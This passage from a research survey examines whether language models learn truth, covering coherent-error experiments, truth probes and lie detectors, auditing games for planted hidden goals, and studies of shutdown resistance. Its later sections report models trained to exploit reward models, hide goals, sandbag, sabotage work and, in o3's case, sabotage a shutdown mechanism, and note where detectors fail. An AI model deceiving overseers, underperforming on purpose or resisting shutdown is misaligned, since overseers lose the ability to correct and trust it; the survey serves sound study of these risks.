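| correct answer beats one wrong answer | 87.4% of pairs |
| probability of the correct answer, compared with one wrong answer | 77.6% |
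| probability of the correct answer, compared with all wrong answers | 59.0% |

So the preference for the correct answer is real, but it is nine points, not 37. The second corpus gave 59.4%. The preference also held when there were four different random errors for every correct solution. The correct answer then kept 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% that frequency alone would give it.

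Smaller models showed no preference for correct answers on the first corpus, with shares of 19%, 32% and 44%. The measure underrates models that haven't learned the mathematics, so these shares don't show that the models preferred wrong answers. In a related experiment, a model of the smallest size scored only 64% after training on correct solutions alone.

When the errors followed one false rule, the preference disappeared. On the first corpus, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at all four model sizes, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter. On the second corpus, the two largest models scored 50.0% and 50.1%. The result was similar for a set of real Wikipedia paragraphs, half of which had their names consistently replaced by other names. The models preferred the original version in only 46–49% of pairs.

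When false solutions follow a consistent rule, models generally prefer whichever kind of solution is more common. The smallest model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. With one false rule of a different design, however, the correct solution was still preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs, and nobody knows what made that rule different.

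### What compression can explain

Krestnikov designed the experiments around the idea that a learner favours whatever lets it describe the data in the fewest bits. A made-up example shows why random and coherent errors should then differ. Suppose half of 1,000 problems are solved correctly, and writing down either the correct rule or a single false one takes 100 bits. If a false system has ten possible errors, listing them takes 40 more bits. Recording which system produced each solution also takes one bit per problem.

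| False answers | Both systems | Which system, for 1,000 problems | Which error, for 500 problems | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one false rule | 200 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,200 |
| one of ten errors, fixed by a digit in the problem | 240 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,240 |
| one of ten errors, at random | 240 | 1,000 | 1,661 | 2,901 |

Recording which of the ten errors occurred each time takes 500 × log₂ 10, or about 1,661, bits. If the false answers follow a rule, this record is unnecessary. Describing the false system then takes about as many bits as describing the correct one, so compression does not favor the truth.

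But the calculation doesn't explain the nine-point preference. The best code uses 1 bit for a correct answer and 1 + 3.32 = 4.32 bits for a random false one. An answer that takes n bits in this code has a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, so the correct answer has a probability of 0.50 and the ten false answers have 0.05 each, which also adds up to 0.50. A perfect compressor would therefore score 50%, and something about how the networks learn must produce the nine-point preference.

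If the networks neglected false systems because those systems take many bits to describe, they should neglect longer systems more. The first version of the paper, in March 2026, claimed that they did. Krestnikov then tested false rules with 1, 4, 16 and 64 stored constants. At 86 million parameters, the share was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, respectively. It did not increase with length, and he withdrew the claim. Longer rules had seemed to help only on the measure that compares the correct answer with a single wrong one. He now describes compression as the motivation for the work, not as a mechanism he has measured.

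The share depended on whether the model could predict which error would appear. In a further experiment, Krestnikov added a wrong constant to multiplication results in the corpus and varied the method of choosing it.

| How the corpus chose the false answer | Share of correct answer, 474 million parameters | 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| at random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| from all the numbers in the problem, which no model learned to do | 54.8% | 54.6% |
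| from three digits | 48.8% | not tested |
| from two digits | 49.2% | not tested |
| from one digit | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| one false rule throughout | 49.9% | 49.3% |

The correct answer lost its advantage when the model could work out the error from the problem. But it still held 65% of the probability at 474 million parameters when compared only with the false answer the corpus would have used. Krestnikov can't tell whether the correct answer's low overall share reflects a move towards the false system or less confidence in the correct answer, partly because the two corpora didn't contain the same problems.

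These results give reason to doubt Bengio's assumption that explanations built on facts will dominate given enough data. A shared misconception is more like a false rule than a random error, and the false rule was at no disadvantage for being false. But Scientist AI would rely on named sources and on a separation between claims and observations, and Krestnikov's corpus has neither. The most useful hidden variable for predicting such a corpus is which system a solution follows, much as it was the author's type for the encyclopedia.

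Facts can also constrain each other, and Krestnikov tried to use this in one experiment by building checks from other areas of mathematics into the problems with coherent errors. The models then preferred the correct solution in 60–71% of pairs, up from 47–51%. This result would follow from Bengio's argument about anchoring meaning. But the evidence is weak, because Krestnikov measured only pairs here, and checks that come out wrong in several ways could raise that score even if the models had no preference for the truth.

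### Learning which source to believe

A model may do better if the text indicates where each claim came from. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this in two stages. They used Pythia, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases.

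1. In the first stage, the model saw questions and answers about each alias, such as that "xyz" was a queen. It also saw definitions, such as "xyz is Cleopatra", and each definition began with one of two random strings that served as the name of its source. The first source was always right about who the alias was, and the second was always wrong.
2. In the second stage, the model saw only definitions of new aliases from the same two sources. It then answered questions about the new aliases.

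The model gave better answers about aliases that the first source had defined. The difference was small but consistent across 20 repetitions. The second stage did not reward this difference, because it contained no questions and the model predicted definitions from both sources equally well. The first stage had changed how much the model used each source's definitions.

In Bengio's terms, the definitions work like communication acts and the answers like factual observations. The experiment shows that a model can learn how reliable a source is from claims it can check and apply this to claims it can't, as Scientist AI would need to do.

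The model's trust in a source could also outweigh the evidence. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues made the first source's definitions right 95% of the time and the second's wrong 95% of the time, the model absorbed the first source's occasional wrong definitions more than the second source's occasional right ones. Yet the questions and answers it had trained on contradicted those wrong definitions. A listener with a posterior for each claim would have done the opposite, since a few direct observations should settle who an alias refers to, whoever defined it.

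Most of these experiments start from a model that already knows who Cleopatra was. In one version, the researchers trained a much smaller model from scratch, using numbers from 0 to 99 instead of people. The effect was weak but statistically clear. This is the closest of these experiments to training a new model on labelled claims, but it has only two sources and one kind of fact. The larger experiments gave some odd results. The effect depended on the word order of the definitions. When questions asked directly for an alias's name, the model did better with a source it had never seen than with the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this, and it went away when they combined the two stages.

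In these experiments, a source counts as reliable if it helps predict the other training text. The researchers warn that a popular conspiracy theory could pass this test, because many other documents would agree with it. Krestnikov's work on coherent errors shows that false claims might pass it easily.

### Claims marked as false

Labeling a claim as false seems to only partly stop a model from absorbing it. In the first stage of the experiment with aliases, the second source was wrong every time, so the best policy was to ignore it. The model still absorbed some of its definitions, and its answers about those aliases were slightly worse than if it had seen no definitions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that seeing an alias and a name together was enough for the model to link them.

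They also replaced the random strings with "is" and "is not", whose meanings the model already knew, and trained the model only on definitions. When asked who an alias was, the model showed that it had learned more from the "is" statements. On questions about the person's attributes, such as which country they lived in, it did no better after "is" statements than after "is not" statements. A model that has read that somebody is not Marie Curie may therefore still connect that person with her country.

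Other researchers have studied how models absorb false claims by fine-tuning them on large numbers of documents written to treat an invented fact as true. *Believe It or Not* (2025) tested whether the apparent source of these documents matters. Some versions cited well-known, credible institutions, some cited plausible invented ones, some removed every sign of authority, and some replaced technical language with plain words. None of these changes strongly affected how well the model learned the false fact. Its learning depended much more on whether the documents agreed with each other and stated the claim directly.

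This fits Krestnikov's finding that models don't filter out consistent falsehoods. It is also what a good listener might do, since all the documents agreed and the invented institutions had no record of mistakes. The test doesn't show what would happen if credible sources denied the claim, or if the documents themselves said it was false.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to train a model to believe whatever facts an instruction listed, even false ones. Before each training document, the researchers put a marked instruction listing the facts the document took for granted. They trained the model to predict the document but not the instruction. This worked better than giving an ordinary model the same instruction, but the belief was weaker than after standard training on false documents, and it gave way when a user argued against it over several turns.

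This is mildly encouraging for a design that depends on labels, because the label seems to have kept the false claim from becoming a fixed belief. But the standard method used 10,000 documents per fact, compared with 200 to 500 here, so the smaller number of documents may also explain part of the difference. And the label introduced a supposed fact, whereas Scientist AI would record only that a particular source had made a claim.

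### Belief, knowledge and fact

A model that separates claims from facts should be able to answer questions about either. Suppose a user says he believes that the Earth is flat, then asks whether he believes it. The answer is yes, although the Earth is round. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) used 13,000 questions to test whether language models can make such distinctions. The published version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (November 2025), covered 24 models.

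All the models tested had trouble acknowledging a user's false belief. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4%, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. These models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures may not describe current ones.

The models seem to have answered a question about the speaker as if it were a question about the world, which is a different mistake from believing what the user said. The leaderboard for *Belief in the Machine*, which covers older models, gives average scores of 80.7% on the beliefs of third parties and 54.4% on the user's own. Models that could not represent a false belief at all should have failed on both. Developers train chat models to correct their users, which may account for some of the gap. If so, the scores reflect that training more than what the models learned from text.

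Factual syntax is meant to separate questions about the world from questions about a speaker. The same test could be applied to a Predictor trained on contextualized records, and a low score would be a bad sign. But a Predictor that reports informed opinion could also score high, since informed people know both that the Earth is round and that some people believe it is flat.

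## Searching for truth inside a language model's activations

A model that reports informed opinion can give the same answers as one that reports facts. Some researchers therefore look for truth in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. A pattern they find there could indicate whether a statement is true, whether the model believes it, or whether the model represents someone else as believing it. These often coincide, so it is hard to tell which one a method has found.

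### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through dozens of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of several thousand numbers called its activations. In a model that processes text from left to right, only the last token of a statement has received information from all the others, so researchers usually use that token's activations.

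A probe is a small classifier that turns these activations, φ(x), into a score between 0 and 1:

p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b)

The function σ maps any number into that range. The weights θ define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score depends on how far the activations lie along it. Training the probe adjusts θ and b but leaves the language model unchanged. Researchers usually train the probe on statements that people have labelled true or false.

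### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to do without labels, which people can't always supply correctly. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One must be true and the other false. To stop the probe from simply detecting the last word, they subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No". They then train the probe to minimise this loss, averaged over all pairs:

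[p(X) − (1 − p(not X))]² + min{p(X), p(not X)}²

The first term is zero when the two scores add up to 1, and the second is zero when at least one score is 0.

| p(X) | p(not X) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The last two rows show that the loss favours confident scores regardless of how confident the model is. A CCS score is therefore not the probability the model assigns to a statement.

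The loss also doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", as with the bridge inspectors' labels. Burns and colleagues tried both interpretations and reported the higher accuracy, so even a useless probe scores at least 50%. On ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% across five models, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly, after correcting for their bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for probes trained on labelled data.

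A further test suggested that CCS could find correct answers in a model's activations even when the model's own answers are wrong. Burns and colleagues began the prompt with several incorrectly answered questions to encourage the model to make mistakes. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The misleading examples had little effect on most of the other models, so this evidence comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

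### Why the loss does not pick out truth

Suppose a model is continuing a story about Alice, a character who rejects much of science. The model has to keep track of her opinions. The table gives made-up answers for four statements.

| Statement X | Is X true? | Does the model believe X? | Does Alice believe X, according to the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whales are mammals. | yes | yes | yes |
| The Earth is flat. | no | no | yes |
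| Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. | no | yes | no |
| Humans and apes share ancestors. | yes | yes | no |

A probe for any of these columns gives X a score of 1 and its negation 0 when the answer is "yes", and the reverse when it is "no". For the flat Earth, the losses are

truth: [0 − (1 − 1)]² + min{0, 1}² = 0

Alice: [1 − (1 − 0)]² + min{1, 0}² = 0

The other rows work the same way, so all three probes have zero loss on all four statements. The 13 other ways of filling a column with "yes" and "no", including the exact reverse of the truth, also give zero loss. Alice's column has zero loss because she has a firm opinion on each statement and never accepts both a statement and its negation.

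Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any probe, even an imperfect one, can be changed to match any yes-or-no property of the questions without changing its loss. This second theorem of theirs requires a loss that treats high and low scores alike, as their corrected version does. Replacing both of the probe's scores for a question with 1 minus their values then reverses its answer but leaves the loss the same. The answers can be reversed one question at a time until they all match the chosen property.

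The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe could express them. Training might still find a probe for truth if truth is more prominent in the activations than the other features. Burns and colleagues expected few other features to pass the consistency test, but given the theorems, that expectation rests on an unproven assumption about how models store information.

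Adding more logical constraints to the loss would rule out only the crudest rivals to truth. Burns and colleagues suggest that statements joined by "and" could in principle show which end of the scale is "true", since "A and B" is true only if both parts are. But if Alice is logical, she believes "A and B" only if she believes both parts, so this test would not distinguish the truth from her beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues expect any set of consistency tests to face this problem, because a model that predicts internet text needs to represent the beliefs of many people and groups.

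In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) suggest two further rivals to truth, "commonly believed" and "true and commonly believed", to argue that coherence alone can't isolate truth. "Commonly believed" has zero loss if most people share a view on every question. "True and commonly believed" is a weaker rival if the probe applies it to both texts in a pair. A true but little-known statement and its negation then both score 0, so the pair has a loss of 1.

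### What the method found in practice

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether CCS finds features other than truth in practice. They gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews and asked whether each was positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. CCS then classified the reviews no better than chance, but in many of the 50 runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting point, it separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

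In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and assigned her a random opinion of each review. CCS predicted Alice's opinion accurately but not the sentiment of the review. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this probe may only detect whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the word after "I think it is", and may not represent Alice's belief at all.

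Their third experiment avoids that problem because Alice gives no opinion on the text being tested. The model saw examples in which Alice identified the topics of texts. She was right except on texts about companies, which she always got wrong because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would give. The probes did well on other topics, so the method had not failed altogether. Two standard methods for finding patterns in unlabelled data mostly gave the right topic for the company texts.

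One of those methods was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the data vary most and ignores logical consistency. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA agreed with each other more than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. They also cite Emmons's analysis of Burns and colleagues' results, which found that PCA was about 97–98% as effective as CCS. CCS therefore seems to work mostly because it compares paired texts, with the consistency loss adding little.

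Levinstein and Herrmann found a simpler failure in LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta. On plain statements and their negations, the CCS loss was close to zero, but accuracy was only 50–57%. At the fourth-last layer, the average score was 0.99 for statements without "not" and 0.01 for those with it, even though CCS subtracts each group's average activations to hide that difference. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), a later attempt to improve the method, acknowledges that once this difference is removed, the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge.

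### What labels add

Labels provide information that CCS lacks about which statements are true. In the example with four statements, labelling "The Earth is flat" as false rules out Alice's column. Also labelling the statements about whales and apes as true leaves only two of the sixteen columns, the truth and the model's belief, which differ only about Philadelphia. A person who shares the model's misconception about Philadelphia would then give that statement a label that selects the model's belief.

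The usual labels are better suited to fact-checking, which depends on whether a statement is true, than to lie detection, which depends on whether the model believes it. According to Farquhar and colleagues, there is no well-defined procedure for labelling statements by what a model knows, as opposed to what people know or think the model knows.

Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the gap between truth and belief with an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. His nephew can make accurate forecasts by reversing the tips, but those forecasts are the opposite of what the uncle believes. A probe trained on labelled data can likewise extract accurate answers from a model without finding its beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann, drawing on work by Harding, therefore count a representation as a belief only if the model itself uses it.

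Labels also establish what a probe's output means only for the kinds of statement they cover. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on plain statements about animals, cities and other subjects, then tested them on statements about science facts and companies, with and without "not". These are the results at the fourth-last layer.

| Test | Science facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| plain statements | 82.1% | 76.6% |
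| negated statements | 37.3% | 46.0% |
| negated statements, after training on their plain versions and on negations from the other subject | 56.8% | 62.9% |

Chance is about 50%, so the first set of probes did worse than guessing on negations. A probe that ignored "not" would have been right about 18% of the time on negated science facts, so the probe tested on those facts may have partly ignored it. More negated examples would probably help, as Levinstein and Herrmann accept. But people can only label statements they know to be true or false, and many other properties coincide with truth in those statements, such as being easy to verify online or accepted by scientists. A probe that had learned one of these properties could fail on the questions people can't answer.

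### Statements the model knows nothing about

A probe with only two answers also has to call a statement true or false when the model has no view of it. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) adds a third answer, "neither", for cases where the model's knowledge gives too little support to both a statement and its negation. CCS would penalize low scores for both. If each scored 0.1, the loss would be 0.65, far more than for a confident mistake.

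Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad obtained such statements by inventing places, drugs, diseases and words that could not have appeared in a model's training data, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They added true and false statements about real cities, drugs and word meanings, half of them negated. Their method trains separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither", and combines the scores. It also examines every token, since the evidence for "Riga is in Latvia" may be clearest at "Latvia" and fade before the end of the sentence.

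The study tested 16 open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Standard two-way probes often labelled the invented statements true or false with high confidence, even when they had a calibrated option to abstain. They also transferred poorly between subjects, while the new method transferred better. With the new method, "true" and "false" lay along two directions of nearly equal importance, rather than at opposite ends of one line. The average was 1.93 on a scale where 1 means a single line and 2 means two equally important directions.

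Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested whether models use the "true" direction by shifting the activations along each method's version of it. They measured how this changed the probability of the correct next word, compared with a random word. The effect was 0.44 standard deviations for the new method and 0.16 for the simplest two-way probe. A probe that Bürger and colleagues designed to handle negation reached 0.41 but transferred poorly to other subjects, so a direction can affect what a model writes without reliably indicating what is true.

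The third answer shows whether the model has a view on a statement, but it doesn't separate truth from belief when the model is confidently wrong. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object that earlier probes learn people's labels instead of the model's knowledge, but their own probe learns "true" and "false" from the same kind of labels. The invented statements may also make the task too easy, because a model could represent "Staakess" as an odd name without representing any doubt about where it is. The researchers call for tests on real facts that a model doesn't know.

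### How context changes the direction

A probe learns a direction from one set of prompts, but the direction may change when the prompt contains other material. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured this in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They told each model to support a statement and then to refute it, and recorded its activations just before it answered. One answer was true and the other false, and the difference between the two sets of activations is the "truth vector":

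v = a(true answer) − a(false answer)

They repeated this with a relevant passage added to the prompt and calculated the angle between the two vectors. In early layers the vectors were almost at right angles. They moved closer together in the middle layers, then either stayed there or moved apart again, but they never became identical.

If context rotates the truth vector by 60 degrees without changing its length, a probe fixed along the original direction picks up only half of the difference between true and false, since cos 60° is 0.5, and at 90 degrees it picks up none.

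Passages that contradicted what a model was assumed to know had the largest effect. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, they turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than irrelevant or meaningless text did. Passages that agreed with the model's assumed knowledge turned it anywhere from 10 degrees less to 2 degrees more than such text. The passages were written for larger models, so the models tested may not have known everything the passages contradicted.

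The angle does not show that the vector represents truth. Swapping the labels on a statement would reverse both of its vectors without changing the angle between them. The measurements would therefore be identical if the vector only marked the difference between supporting a statement and refuting it. Adarsh and colleagues also trained labelled probes, which were usually most accurate in the middle layers, so information about truth is present in the activations. But the angles alone can't show whether a contradictory passage changes what the model believes or adds a record of the passage's claims.

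### Comparing likelihoods instead of activations

Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, avoid choosing a direction in the activations. They ask how probable a model finds the same claim y after a description of factual statements and after a description of non-factual ones:

E(y) = log q(y | factual) − log q(y | non-factual)

By Bayes' rule, adding to this difference the prior log-odds that a claim is true, and then applying σ, gives a probability that the claim is true. The subtraction removes anything that raises or lowers the claim's likelihood equally under both descriptions, such as rare words.

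The measure needs no training and no labels, but it works only moderately well. Srey and colleagues tested it on 24 versions of recent models, with up to 14 billion parameters, using 48,680 statements in eight languages. The chance that a true claim would outscore a false one averaged 0.689. It averaged 0.694 when they instead asked the models whether each claim was true and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False". The measure did better than asking in English, at 0.778 against 0.744, but reached only 0.581 in Hindi.

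The measure did have the smallest average gap between its stated probabilities and the actual share of true claims, at 11.5 percentage points. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a method that always answered 0.5 would have no gap on a set where half the claims are true, and the measure pulls its answers towards 0.5 by dividing the evidence by the number of tokens. For example, if a ten-token claim has a total log-evidence of 3 and an even prior, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.95. Dividing by ten reduces the evidence to 0.3 and the probability to 0.57. The gap grew to about 40 points when the share of true claims was far from the assumed half. Supplying the correct share reduced it to as little as 4 points, but that share is often unknown.

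This method relies on the model's understanding of the word "factual". A model that learned the word from human text may use it to predict what people write when they present something as fact. A misconception found in many reference works could then score as high as a true statement. Scientist AI's factual syntax has the same problem.

### Whether probes can detect lies

A prompt can also ask a model to write as somebody who rejects the facts. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) gave three models personas such as conspiracy theorists and collected 8,916 responses, which people checked. They tested whether eight probes would flag the falsehoods or follow the persona's beliefs. Many of the probes failed, especially when the true and false answers came from the same persona, because recognising the persona doesn't then help a probe to tell them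 apart.

A persona's false statement is not necessarily a lie by the model, and it is hard to establish what the model itself believes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) addressed this by training 13 models to hide beliefs that he could verify in their written reasoning. He tested four lie detectors: two kinds of activation probe, a classifier based on output probabilities, and a judge that reads the model's reasoning. On 31 ordinary models prompted to lie, with up to a trillion parameters, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. On the 13 specially trained models, every detector except the judge got much worse. The judge's accuracy, averaged over lies and honest answers, was 82%, but Cooney notes that it had an advantage because he had chosen models whose beliefs were readable in their reasoning. He concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about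 what a model believes.

Even a perfect detector of false statements would miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some open models can reliably mislead without saying anything false. A probe for truth or belief would also fail to flag the drug company investigator's report, unless it could detect what he wants the listener to conclude.

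## Identifying a language model's hidden goal

The easiest way to test a method for inferring a speaker's goals is to try it on speakers whose goals are already known. Researchers do this in auditing games, where they train a language model to pursue a goal and conceal it, then ask auditors who don't know the goal to find it.

### Planting a goal and looking for it

Anthropic published the best-known auditing game in March 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, have biases that lead them to overrate certain features of an answer. Anthropic trained a language model to exploit these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four human teams that audited the model found this goal. Other researchers built an open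 copy of the model using specially written documents, demonstrations of the behaviour, and further training that discouraged it from disclosing its goal, as Shenoy, Yang and colleagues outline in *Introspection Adapters* (2026).

People can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer afterwards. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described AI agents that can start afresh each time. A single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts. The agents tended to stick to their early ideas, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Success depended mainly on interpretability tools, which examine the model's internal workings, and a tool for searching its training data. The researchers had developed the agents on this game, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

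Sheshadri and colleagues extended the test to 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half learned their behaviour from conversations demonstrating it, and half from 40,000 invented documents describing it. The researchers then provoked the models into confessing, had a language model rewrite the confessions without the revealing parts, and trained the models on the results. For half of the models, this training also penalised the original confessions.

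The auditor, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and made ten guesses. It succeeded if any of them was right. This is a generous standard, since somebody with a list of the 14 behaviours could pick ten at random and succeed 71% of the time, but the agent had to come up with its own hypotheses.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| ordinary chat | 35.5% |
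| chat, and a tool that steers the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| chat, and summaries of another agent's conversations with the model | 30.9% |
| chat, and many machine-written openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| chat, and many prompts that make the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| chat, and many machine-written texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The best tools made the model continue a text instead of answering a question, as in Cywiński and colleagues' work on models with secrets. The tools' success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. On models trained on documents, continuing texts revealed the behaviour 87% of the time, or 83% if training had penalised confessions. On models trained on demonstrations and penalised for confessing, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and the average success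 rate was 22%.

This pattern suggests that the tools partly detect traces of the training. One model had learned to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the agent had the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to the correct hypothesis. A goal that emerged gradually in ordinary training might not leave such obvious traces.

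Later tools have not clearly done better than continuing texts. Shenoy and colleagues train hundreds of copies of a model, each with a known behaviour, then train a single add-on that makes every copy describe its own behaviour. The add-on also works on copies with behaviours it was not trained on. It raised the agent's success rate on AuditBench to 59%, against 53% for the next-best tool they compared, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for continuing texts. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports success rates of 83–91% for a better way of steering models towards honesty, but it tested only the models trained with documents, on which continuing texts does about as well.

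Researchers need to check that a model actually shows the behaviour they planted in it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them. A model passed if it showed its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and showed it much more often than the control, Qwen3-14B. Only seven passed, so an auditor who found nothing unusual in one of the other six may have had little to find.

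### From behaviours to a goal

Many of the behaviours in AuditBench, such as becoming more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, are habits rather than goals. The model that exploits reward models is a harder test, because one goal accounts for 52 behaviours. The open copy of this model admitted to two of them without the add-on of Shenoy and colleagues and 16 with it, but never mentioned that it was trying to get high scores from reward models.

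An auditor with a list of a model's 16 odd behaviours has to work out whether they share a cause. Behaviours that training never demonstrated are better evidence of a shared goal than those it did, because a model that had learned a list of separate habits would also show the trained ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a given untrained behaviour has probability 0.05 in a model with separate habits and 0.5 in a model whose goal is high scores. If the two explanations started out equally likely, seeing that behaviour raises the probability of the goal from 0.50 to 0.91. One of the 16 behaviours was untrained, though its weight as evidence also depends on how many other untrained behaviours did not appear.

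Models can also acquire goals that nobody planted. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) studied a model trained with a reward model that was meant to promote helpfulness but could also encourage flattery. The paper's method identified a misaligned objective in 59% of trials, compared with 44% for choosing from a list of 15 objectives written in advance. The difference is well within the margin of error, but the new method did not need the list. More than one goal can still fit the same behaviour, as *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) notes.

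*Spilling the Beans* separates detecting whether a model has a hidden goal from identifying that goal. Checking for one particular goal is usually easier than searching for an unknown one. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and gave them to an auditor along with two harmless versions. Working with an automated agent, the auditor put the probability of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the other two.

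The automated agent, working alone, flagged only one of the three saboteurs, even though none had been trained to hide what they did. It had recorded clear sabotage by all three, but it averaged the scores from about 2,100 conversations, which hid the evidence. If 20 of those conversations scored 10 for misconduct and the rest scored 2, the average would be only 2.08. The human auditor found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

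Models that do hide their goals are much harder to catch. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) trained models to underperform on purpose, and Shenoy and colleagues report that none of ten detection methods reliably identified them. With the add-on, two of these models described some kind of deliberate underperformance in 33% of their responses, but comparable models without this behaviour did so in 16% of theirs. If an auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is underperforming on purpose, one such admission raises that to only 19%.

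### When models resist being shut down

The most disputed case involves a goal that nobody planted. Palisade Research gave language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even after being instructed to allow the shutdown. This behaviour might have come from a goal of survival, as some people concluded, or only from a goal of finishing the problems.

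In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested these explanations by changing the instructions in a similar environment. *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* reports how often Gemini 2.5 Pro complied across 1,000 runs of each condition.

| Condition | Asked for the next problem at once, as instructed |
|---|---|
| no advance warning | 7% |
| advance warning that a shutdown message might appear and the model must comply | 84% |
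| clear instruction that allowing the shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| the same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| original instructions, but the shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

In the last condition, complying meant carrying out the shutdown instruction. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three conditions. The team counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance, including attempts to save results or submit answers early, so the 7% in the first row does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in 93% of runs.

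A transcript from the original test can't show whether a model resists shutdown to finish its task or to survive. If a model with either goal would resist 90% of the time, seeing resistance leaves the odds between the two goals unchanged. Now suppose the instructions make clear that the shutdown matters more than the task. A model that wants to do its assigned task would comply perhaps 99% of the time, while one that wants to survive still has a reason to resist and might comply only half the time. Ten compliant runs would then favour the task goal over the survival goal by (0.99 / 0.5)¹⁰, or about 900 to 1.

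The condition in which the shutdown comes after the task does not depend on how a model weighs competing instructions. It works like Ward and colleagues' test of intention. Once the maths is finished, a model that resisted shutdown only to complete it has no reason to resist, but a model whose goal is to survive still does.

The clearer instructions also told Gemini to keep requesting problems, because it had sometimes stopped acting, treating this as the way to accept the shutdown. Part of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore come from clarifying what counted as compliance. The DeepMind team also accept that Gemini could have a weak survival drive that always gives way to clear instructions, which would produce 100% compliance too. Their results are evidence only against a drive strong enough to override clear instructions in this environment.

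Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, but some resistance remained. The DeepMind team tested Palisade's wording and found that it worked less well than their own. A Palisade researcher replied that the instruction giving priority to the shutdown had not eliminated resistance in every model Palisade tested. The researcher also said that Palisade had never claimed to find a survival drive, and agreed that the behaviour came largely from something like a drive to complete the task. The researcher was not surprised that somebody could find instructions that remove a particular behaviour, and considered it harder to explain when and why the behaviour occurs.

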